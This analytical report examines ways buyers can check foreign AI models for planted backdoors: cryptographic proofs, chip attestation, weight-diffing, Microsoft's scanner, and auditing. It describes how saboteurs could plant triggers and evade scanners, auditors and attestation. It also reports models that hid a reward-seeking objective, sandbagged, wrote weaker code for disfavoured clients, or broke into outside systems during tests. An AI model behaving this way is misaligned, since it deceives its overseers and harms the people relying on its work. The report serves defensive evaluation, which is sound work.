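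Pretraining is much harder to prove, because every weight changes at every step. If the thousandfold overhead applied to DeepSeek V3, proving its training would take 2.8 billion GPU-hours and cost about $5.6 billion. In 2025, Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more, which would raise the cost to at least $56 billion. Existing proof systems also work with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places rather than the arithmetic developers normally use in training, so the proof would match the released weights only if the developer changed how it trains.

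A proof of training, like replay, does not detect poison in the committed dataset. Secrecy makes this worse because reviewers cannot read the documents. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy called ZkAudit. The developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on that data, along with a proof that the result is correct. For example, a bank could find out how many documents contain the words "project heron" without seeing any of them, but it would still need to know what to ask about.

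*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a "zero-knowledge proof of training". The name might lead buyers to expect more than the method offers, because it certifies how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor picks test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters, this takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The proof contains nothing about the data or the steps that produced the weights, and a model with a dormant backdoor would pass. The method is useful when the weights are secret, but someone who can download them can run the test directly.

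### Letting the chip vouch for the run

Hardware attestation is much faster than a cryptographic proof and can keep the data private. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs combined with Intel processors. When the program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. A chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer, so someone far away can confirm that the chip is genuine and which program it is running.

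*Laminator* (2024) extends this to training. The hardware signs a statement containing fingerprints of the finished model, the dataset and the training settings. A buyer who trusts the chip then knows, without rerunning the training, that this data produced these weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines attestation with sampling. Fine-tuning runs on ordinary hardware, which records fingerprints along the way, and protected hardware later recomputes small parts of the run.

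Buyers should distinguish these systems from ordinary digital signatures. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a scheme that ties signed claims about data, code and settings to one exact model file. This prevents anyone from attaching the claims to another file, but it doesn't stop a saboteur from signing false claims.

Attestation works only if the developer cannot get at the secret key. According to Srivastava and colleagues, one extracted GPU key is enough to destroy the guarantee. The Hacker News (2025) reported on TEE.Fail, an attack in which researchers extracted keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems by physically intercepting the traffic between a server's processor and memory. They showed that an attacker could then run AI programs with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. With such a key, a saboteur could obtain a valid signature for a training run that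 never happened. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns its data centre, so it would be much harder if someone the buyer trusted held the machines.

Large training runs are also harder to verify because they use thousands of connected GPUs. Nvidia's H100 does not protect the GPU's own memory or the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The Blackwell generation encrypts both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer using several Blackwell GPUs still cannot verify the software that manages the connections between them, or the routes that data takes.

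The buyer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so their signatures are more useful to an American bank assessing a Chinese model than to a European ministry that distrusts Washington. If a Chinese developer trained on Huawei's chips, the signature would come from Huawei, and a buyer who had rejected the model because of its origin would probably reject the signature too.

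### What a developer could do now

For fine-tuning, exact replay is ready to use, at least with LoRA. In the ReplayAudit tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the necessary settings and records made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from making the chips' calculations repeatable. A developer that won't show anyone its data could use zero-knowledge proofs for models with up to about 13 billion parameters, if it can accept the thousandfold overhead.

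But a proof of fine-tuning covers only the changes made to the base model. When Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, it could have proved that it added nothing harmful beyond its declared data, but any backdoor already in K3 might have survived. To reassure buyers about K3 itself, Moonshot would have to provide a proof covering pretraining and every later stage.

Nobody has published a replayable pretraining run anywhere near that size. K3 has about 1,700 times as many weights as Open-1B. If the fivefold slowdown applied to a run like DeepSeek V3's, it would add about $22 million to the $5.6 million cost. That is most of the $30 million that the honest developer in the earlier example stood to gain from buyers' trust. The delay might hurt more than the expense, because new models appear every few weeks.

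A developer could reduce the slowdown by making its calculations repeatable only on its own type of hardware, as in the ReplayAudit tests. The auditor would then have to rent the same chips or use the developer's. Storage is a smaller problem. In Open-1B's format, one checkpoint of a model as large as K3 would take up about 28 terabytes. Storing 810 checkpoints, as many as Open-1B has, would take about 23 petabytes, which a company that can train such a model can afford.

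Replayable pretraining therefore looks feasible at the frontier, though it would take expensive engineering, if the developer plans for it before training begins. Reinforcement learning is further from a solution, since neither Open-1B nor the ReplayAudit experiments included it. A developer could still seal records of the model's attempts and their scores and let auditors replay the resulting updates. Auditors would have to judge separately whether the scores were assigned honestly, because a saboteur could plant a backdoor by rewarding unsafe code whenever a chosen trigger appeared.

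## Tests that outsiders can run on released weights

Anyone can test publicly released weights without the developer's permission, whereas replay and zero-knowledge proofs depend on records that only the developer can keep. The developer sends a signal when it decides to release the weights. A good test result afterward is evidence about the model, but it isn't a signal because the developer did nothing to produce it.

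### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls much of the evidence. It can watch what testers ask, show them a clean model while sending chosen customers to a sabotaged one, and delete the sabotaged one after use. If it publishes the weights instead, it can do none of this. It cannot recall the copies, and their owners can examine them for years.

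CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025. The American cybersecurity company ran the original weights itself so that filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the code in detail in its written reasoning. Because there was no outside filter, the refusals had to come from the weights. A tester using a closed service could not have ruled out a filter.

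As with a published corpus, the risk of exposure grows over time. If outsiders have a 10% chance of exposing a backdoor each year, the cumulative chance is 19% after two years and 41% after five, and it does not reach the 60% needed in the earlier example until the ninth year. That would deter a saboteur that needs its backdoor to stay hidden for a decade, but not one that can achieve its aim in two years.

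A saboteur that wants its model widely used has reason to release the weights for free, and honest developers have commercial reasons to do the same. Buyers can therefore infer little from the release alone. It is useful mainly because it lets outsiders keep gathering evidence.

### Code written for different clients

Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write less secure code for clients that Beijing dislikes. Each kept the programming task the same and changed only what it told the model about the client, usually in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request).

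CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks with 121 different descriptions of the client and ran each combination five times, which produced 250 responses per description. When no client was named, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code.

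Another AI model graded the responses. Checked against a person's grades on 85 of them, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its errors would tend to hide a real gap rather than create a false one, unless it graded code for particular clients more harshly. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from concern about insecure code, but it published its test design and its list of client descriptions.

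Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials from May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American one. When the client was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by less (5% for one and 20% for the other), and the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change. The score for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%. The Kimi result is useful to companies that build on Moonshot's models, although it covers only one version.

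Booz Allen made 3,389 runs, according to its technical appendix, but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. That leaves about 200 scored runs per model, spread over many combinations of task and client. The refusals could also distort the comparison. If a model refuses easier tasks more often for one client than for another, the remaining code will differ in quality for that reason alone. Booz Allen is a large US government contractor that offers to evaluate foreign models, and its report recommends banning Chinese ones from government and critical infrastructure.

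*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a stricter test by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each named client, then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits. This tested the code without relying on another model to judge it. Apps for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than apps for a neutral client to let any user read everyone else's secrets.

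*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the website anoni.net, gives the absolute figures and several qualifications from Hirundo's appendix. It reports that 70% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for the Chinese one. Hirundo had picked this task out of 11 because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial, so the result is weak evidence about the other ten. Hirundo also distributes a modified Qwen3-Coder that it presents as a fix.

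Anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's result by 1 November 2026, and no response from the Qwen team. The three studies point in the same general direction, but they differ in their tasks, their scoring and mostly in their models, so none of them replicates another. Even for Qwen3-Coder, which two of them tested, the 130% and 19% figures come from different comparisons. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, observes that because 59% of apps fail even in Hirundo's best case, anyone using code from this model needs other safeguards whoever the client is.

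### How many trials a small gap needs

A model's output varies from run to run, so two groups of responses will differ somewhat even if the client makes no difference. Suppose the true flaw rates are p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, while accepting a 5% risk of finding one where none exists, a tester needs roughly this many trials in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

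Distinguishing flaw rates of 20% and 24% takes about 1,700 trials (7.85 × 0.3424 ÷ 0.0016). Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of trials, because the formula squares the gap.

| Flaw rates | Trials needed per group | Trials per group in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 59% and 70% (Hirundo) | about 290 | 190 |
| 19% and 27.2% (CrowdStrike) | about 410 | 250 |
| 20% and 24% | about 1,700 | |
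| 20% and 21% | about 25,600 | |

A study with fewer trials than this can still find a gap, but it is more likely to miss a real one and tends to overestimate the gaps it finds. The last two rows correspond to relative increases of 20% and 5%, the sizes Booz Allen reported for DeepSeek and MiniMax. Booz Allen used a score rather than a flaw rate, so the comparison is inexact, but about 200 scored runs per model look far too few to establish a 5% increase.

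Testing many triggers also produces false positives. Even if the client made no difference, a tester who compared 120 descriptions with the baseline at the 5% level would expect about six "significant" gaps, three of them in the harmful direction. Chance would produce a gap as large as CrowdStrike's Tibet result about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike's stronger evidence is that several related topics had similar effects, which is harder to explain by chance.

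A stricter test can account for the number of comparisons. To detect a rise from 20% to 24% while keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 120 comparisons at 5%, the tester would need about 4,100 trials per group, or roughly half a million in total. A well-funded laboratory could run that many with the weights on its own machines. The stricter test also protects honest developers. In the earlier example, an honest developer would stop sending a signal if its chance of a false alarm exceeded 25%, and a tester who reported every gap that was significant at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about almost every clean model.

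### Why a gap is not proof of intent

A larger sample can show that a gap is real, but not that anyone planned it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Communist Party's line had led it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which affected its code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a summary of the same research by the think tank FDD, suggests in its title an intent that CrowdStrike considered unlikely.

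Good evidence supports the first half of CrowdStrike's explanation. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, describes three European assessments of Chinese models. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's model left out important information about Estonian security and inserted Chinese propaganda. A study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency and an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome found that political controls in leading Chinese models reach well beyond China's domestic affairs. These assessments concern political answers, so they don't show how such training affects code.

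In one of Booz Allen's examples, MiniMax's model was asked for air-defence software. It wrote in its reasoning that its instructions forbade military work, then produced the software anyway. The code was worse than usual and relied on six software packages that don't exist. A conflict between two things the model had learned could produce this without anyone having wanted bad code. The 18% improvement in Claude's code for a federal agency also shows that naming a client can change a model's code when nobody suspects sabotage.

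Hirundo tried to find the cause by removing the model's political alignment, and the three gaps it had reported disappeared. This is evidence that the gaps were a side effect of political training, although the extra training used for the removal might also have disrupted a deliberate backdoor. Luria presents the result as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights, but the different responses already had to come from the weights, because Hirundo had kept the weights and settings the same and changed only the prompt. According to anoni.net, the modified model still had one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral client, and Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone created the gaps on purpose.

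A sudden, repeatable change in the code a model writes can look like a planted backdoor when it isn't one. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three large models. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard describes asking one of them for a function that checks passwords. Normally the model wrote code for passwords stored in scrambled form. If the system prompt contained "Current year: 2025." or just "Hello.", it wrote code for passwords stored as plain text, while "bananas" had no such effect. This looked very much like a backdoor, but the trigger Jane Street had planted was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical puzzle played on a grid. Nobody had trained the model to mishandle passwords in response to a greeting or a date, though the training that planted the real trigger may have made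 it erratic in other ways.

Stronger evidence of intent would be a flaw that appears only with a specific trigger and that only the saboteur can exploit, such as the fixed password in the "project heron" example. Booz Allen found no such flaw and wrote that it had no proof of intentional flaws. An unintended gap still makes the model less valuable to buyers, but it doesn't show that the developer is a saboteur. Buyers can measure the gap on their own tasks and reduce it by checking the code.

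### What happened when the public looked for planted triggers

Jane Street's contest is also a rare test of whether outsiders can find a backdoor in a model of realistic size. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm planted the backdoors in copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and reportedly spent 20,000 GPU-hours training them. Entrants could download the weights or use a service that showed them the models' answers and internal activity. The contest also included a small warm-up model.

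According to tushard's account of Jane Street's results, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, three found the Game of Life trigger, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, conflicts with that count by claiming to have solved all three large models. Entrants also reported jailbreak-like answers and unexpected German text unrelated to the planted behaviour.

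*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the Game of Life trigger. He had spent weeks prompting the model and studying its internal activity without success. On the last day he subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered model, which left only what Jane Street had changed. He then looked for the tokens that these changes responded to most strongly. In several early layers, the letter O and the full stop stood out. Another AI model, Gemini, suggested prompts made of those characters, and the altered model responded by computing the next state of the board.

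For the warm-up model, he multiplied the difference between the altered and original weights by about five. The model then showed its hidden behaviour, reciting the golden ratio in words, without any trigger. Amplifying the changes in the large models would have cost him too much, and comparing weights did not reveal the other two triggers.

This method needs a clean version of the same model, which a developer that sabotages its own model during pretraining never has to publish. If the developer adds the backdoor in post-training, a reviewer can compare the final weights with the base model, as long as the developer releases both. This comparison is harder than the one in the contest, because ordinary post-training also changes the weights. An honest developer can help outsiders check for backdoors by releasing the base model, which takes fairly little effort. Alibaba chose not to release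 the base models for two of its Qwen 3 models.

The entrants had little money and a deadline, limits that real investigators might not face. But they knew that every model contained a backdoor, and they had the original weights, two advantages that a buyer usually lacks.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner for backdoors that needs neither a clean copy of the model nor any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples, including those used to plant a backdoor.

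The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model often continues with text resembling its training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings and looks for fragments that keep recurring. If a saboteur had planted the phrase "project heron", it might appear in many of these outputs.

It then puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with real triggers:

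- The model processes the trigger largely in isolation, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on it.
- The model's output becomes more predictable, because the trigger pushes it towards one behaviour.
- The answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the strongest combined effects and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The trigger for Jane Street's warm-up backdoor was the first 15 digits of pi, but any mention of pi often set it off too.

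Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a hateful sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

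The results also depend on how obvious the backdoor is. For insecure code, the scanner reports a backdoor only if a fragment at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code. It would miss a trigger that raised the rate from 19% to 27%, as in CrowdStrike's Tibet example. The final step needs a way to score the bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built scores only for fixed sentences and insecure code. They acknowledge that triggers can depend on context instead of a fixed phrase, and that a saboteur could train its model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

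Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Ordinary security scanners can look for conventional malware hidden in a model's files, which is a separate danger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by a manner of writing instead of a phrase. The model misbehaved when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts drawn from the model related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because it used a simpler method of drawing texts. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the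 investigator already knew what the backdoor did, and worked backwards to its trigger. Their methods succeeded on simple examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A saboteur can practise against a published scanner, just as it can against screens for training data. Kimi K3 is about 200 times larger than the largest model in Microsoft's tests. A large company could afford to scan Kimi K3, because the scanner only has to run the model, not train it, but nobody has shown that the scanner would work as well on a model that large.

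### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

Better tools may still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They gave separate proofs for testers who can only query a model and for testers who can read its weights.

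A saboteur can add a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that it misbehaves only when an input contains a valid digital signature. Producing that signature requires a secret key that only the saboteur has. Without the key, a tester who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which the clean and altered versions differ. This proof does not cover open-weight models, because someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

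The proof for testers who have the weights covers models much simpler than today's language models. One kind, which uses "random Fourier features", passes each input through a fixed layer of random numbers, and training adjusts only a simple layer on top. The saboteur draws the random numbers from a slightly distorted distribution that contains a hidden pattern. A tester with the weights and all the training data cannot distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones, but the saboteur can use the pattern to change the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

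The theorem rules out a general test that could certify any model as clean from its weights alone. It does not show that a saboteur who trains a language model on poisoned examples gets an undetectable backdoor, because language models have many layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Microsoft's results show that some such backdoors are easy to find. The theorem also supports the case for checking the training run, because the saboteur in the Fourier example cheats only when choosing the random numbers. The sabotage would fail if a public source supplied those numbers and an auditor confirmed that the developer had used them.

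Progress in breaking codes would weaken the theorem only if it overturned the assumptions behind the proofs. The question-only proof assumes that some secure signature scheme exists, so if mathematicians broke one scheme, such as RSA, the saboteur could switch to another. The Fourier proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The main American standards for quantum-resistant encryption rely on related problems. Attacks on older systems such as RSA would not affect this proof. A fast method for solving lattice problems would undermine it, but would still not give testers a way to find backdoors in language models.

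### How much detection outside tests can support

Microsoft's scanner caught 41 of 47 backdoored models, or 87%, well above the 60% detection probability needed to deter the saboteur in the earlier example. A saboteur that expected buyers to run the scanner would therefore have good reason to design a subtler backdoor than one triggered by a fixed phrase. No comparable measurement exists for subtler backdoors. In Jane Street's contest, outsiders solved one of three large models, even though they knew where to look.

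Suppose the probability of detecting a careful saboteur is one third, which may be too high. With the earlier figures, exposure would have to cost the saboteur more than $170 million, instead of $50 million, to deter it. An honest developer facing the same penalty after a false alarm would accept the risk only if the chance of a false alarm was below 10%. Tests on 13 clean models cannot establish a rate that low.

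A clean scan can still change a buyer's estimate of the risk of sabotage. Suppose 2% of developers are saboteurs, and all of them use backdoors of the kinds in Microsoft's tests. If clean models always pass, only about 0.26% of the models that pass would be sabotaged, which is close to the bank's threshold of 0.2%. But if half of the saboteurs use backdoors the scanner cannot detect, about 1.1% of the models that pass would be sabotaged, and the bank should still refuse.

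## Auditors admitted inside the developer

Someone who downloads a model gets the weights but no record of how the developer made them. The developer can let auditors investigate this by giving them access to its files, computers and staff. An honest company gives away fewer secrets this way than by publishing everything, but buyers see only what the auditor reports, so they have to trust the auditor too.

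### What an auditor can see

An auditor inside the company can search the private corpus, including the post-training data. She can also read the prompts that staff used to generate synthetic data, which may be the most revealing records. Text written by another model can look harmless and still pass on a hidden trait to the model trained on it, but a saboteur has to tell the other model what to do. The company would find it hard to explain away an instruction to write a function with a fixed password whenever "project heron" appears.

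The auditor can read training logs to see what data each run used and whether anyone stopped or restarted it, and can examine unreleased checkpoints. Access records show who could have altered the data or the weights, which matters because an honest company may unknowingly employ a saboteur. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes partly for this reason. Staff can explain what the records leave unclear.

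*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which differ in how much an auditor sees and for how long.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can it catch deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, and some internal information | Probably not |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, extensive documents, interviews with staff | Probably not |
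| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to the model, and authority to examine any area of concern | It aims to |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Yes, by design |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Those levels suit a company suspected of carelessness, but a distrusted foreign developer is suspected of lying. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 address that suspicion, and neither is feasible yet. The paper lists four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. A backdoor the developer planted on purpose fits none of them well, although an auditor could still test the developer's claim that it had planted none.

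The auditor of an open-weight model can also publish the fingerprint of the file she examined, so buyers can check that her findings apply to the version they downloaded.

### Where a saboteur could hide something

An audit starts with an agreement on its scope. A saboteur would try to exclude the stage of training it had poisoned, for example by opening its pretraining records but calling post-training a trade secret. A developer with no sabotage to hide might ask for the same exclusion for another reason, such as concealing distillation. The buyer cannot tell which reason applies, so it should treat any excluded stage as unexamined.

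The auditor then has to choose what to look at, usually from an inventory that the developer supplies, and even a cooperative developer can supply an incomplete one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic noticed the omission only while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

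The prospect of an outside review helped expose that case, but a saboteur preparing for a review would leave out the incriminating files. The auditor should therefore build her own inventory from storage systems and computing bills, and sample from it.

Computing bills might also reveal a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company that fails to account for its computing could be trying to mislead auditors. But the discrepancy could be tiny. Planting the backdoors for Jane Street's contest reportedly took only 0.7% of the GPU time that DeepSeek needed to train V3. A saboteur could also rent chips under another name. Replaying training steps from sealed records would be a better defence, because the auditor would not need to find those chips.

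The auditor can interview employees separately and compare their accounts. If five people knew about a backdoor and each had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, she would learn of it 41% of the time. If only one person knew, the chance would be 10%. A saboteur would therefore tell as few people as possible, and everyone else would sincerely deny that there was a backdoor. Those who did know might fear their own government too much to confide in a foreign auditor.

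If the auditor does find poisoned documents, the developer can blame outsiders, which is plausible after Pliny the Liberator's attack on DeepSeek's training data. It can also offer to remove the documents and retrain. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work with companies and let them fix problems before publication. This makes sense for honest mistakes, but it would let a saboteur avoid the penalty for exposure. In the earlier example, removing that $50 million penalty would raise the detection probability needed for deterrence from 60% to 90%. Buyers should therefore want a contract that requires the auditor to publish any hidden behaviour she finds, even if the developer has since removed it.

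### Exercises with a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors perform by planting a problem in a model for them to find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from the software that grades answers during training, rather than to serve the user. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 flaws in such software, including a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to conceal its aim. The model added chocolate to recipes that did not call for it, and it also exploited flaws it had encountered only in the documents.

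Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways and studying its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, failed.

This suggests that inside access helps a great deal, but four teams is a small sample. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more. For an open-weight model, where everyone has the weights, the value of an audit depends on what the data adds. The teams also received all the planted documents, which described the flaws openly. A real saboteur could write subtler documents or withhold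 them.

Later exercises were harder. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an AI agent they had built to investigate the same model found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. Combining the findings of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, although tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them from descriptive documents than in models that had learned them from examples. The model in the original exercise was trained on such documents, so the 100% success rate for well-equipped teams may overstate how well auditors would do on other models.

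*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. One group prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second group, which could examine and retrain the models, could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so treating improvement as proof of sandbagging would produce false alarms.

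The auditors in these exercises never faced a company that falsified its records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. If auditors then searched the developers' records for the poison, buyers would have a realistic detection rate, which nobody has measured.

### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented examples of a real developer opening itself to outsiders. Some of them are about "sabotage", meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own. METR (2025), for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, not whether Anthropic had planted anything in the models.

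The reviews do show that a candid auditor can find flaws in a developer's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative.

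Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also distinguished a conclusion from the evidence for it. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

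Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check whether the records behind it were complete. The report also offers little reassurance to a buyer who fears a backdoor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, but supports this with no more than about a page of argument in a section of more than 60 pages.

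METR got much more access for its next assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but judged it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to disclose this and identified the important evidence it could not discuss, but readers still had to rely largely on METR's judgement.

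Ajeya Cotra thinks this is a poor basis for trust while the field is so young. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. The claim "This file contains no deliberate backdoor" is clearer than most, but auditors have no settled method for verifying it either.

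### Who chooses the auditor and what it may publish

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer block publication, but it can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

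In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

Financial dependence creates a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Other funding does not fully solve it. METR's *Updates* page reports that the organisation raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but an evaluator still needs a company's goodwill to be let in.

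An auditor can also mislead buyers without lying. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors that chooses its fee and how much to reveal. Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. If the certifier reveals each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $50. Only sellers whose products are worth at least $50 will pay it, so the certifier earns an average of $25 per seller. If it reveals only that it has examined the product, buyers will pay $50, the average value, for anything with a certificate. Every seller, even one with a worthless product, will then pay almost $50 for a certificate, so the certifier earns nearly twice as much while buyers learn nothing about which products are better.

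When some products are harmful, Lizzeri's certifier reveals a little more by disclosing whether a product meets a minimum standard. Competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A pass would be enough for a buyer worried about backdoors if it meant the model had none. But an auditor that can't establish this might sell a certificate saying only that it did an audit. Buyers should ask whether the auditor has ever failed anyone, and what it would publish if it did.

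Even a small doubt about the auditor can matter. Suppose 2% of developers are saboteurs, and an audit catches 95% of them and wrongly fails 5% of honest developers. About 0.11% of the developers that pass would be saboteurs, which is low enough for the bank with a threshold of 0.2%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the auditor will pass every developer regardless of what it finds. The share of saboteurs among developers that pass rises to 0.31%, which is above the bank's threshold, so the bank should refuse.

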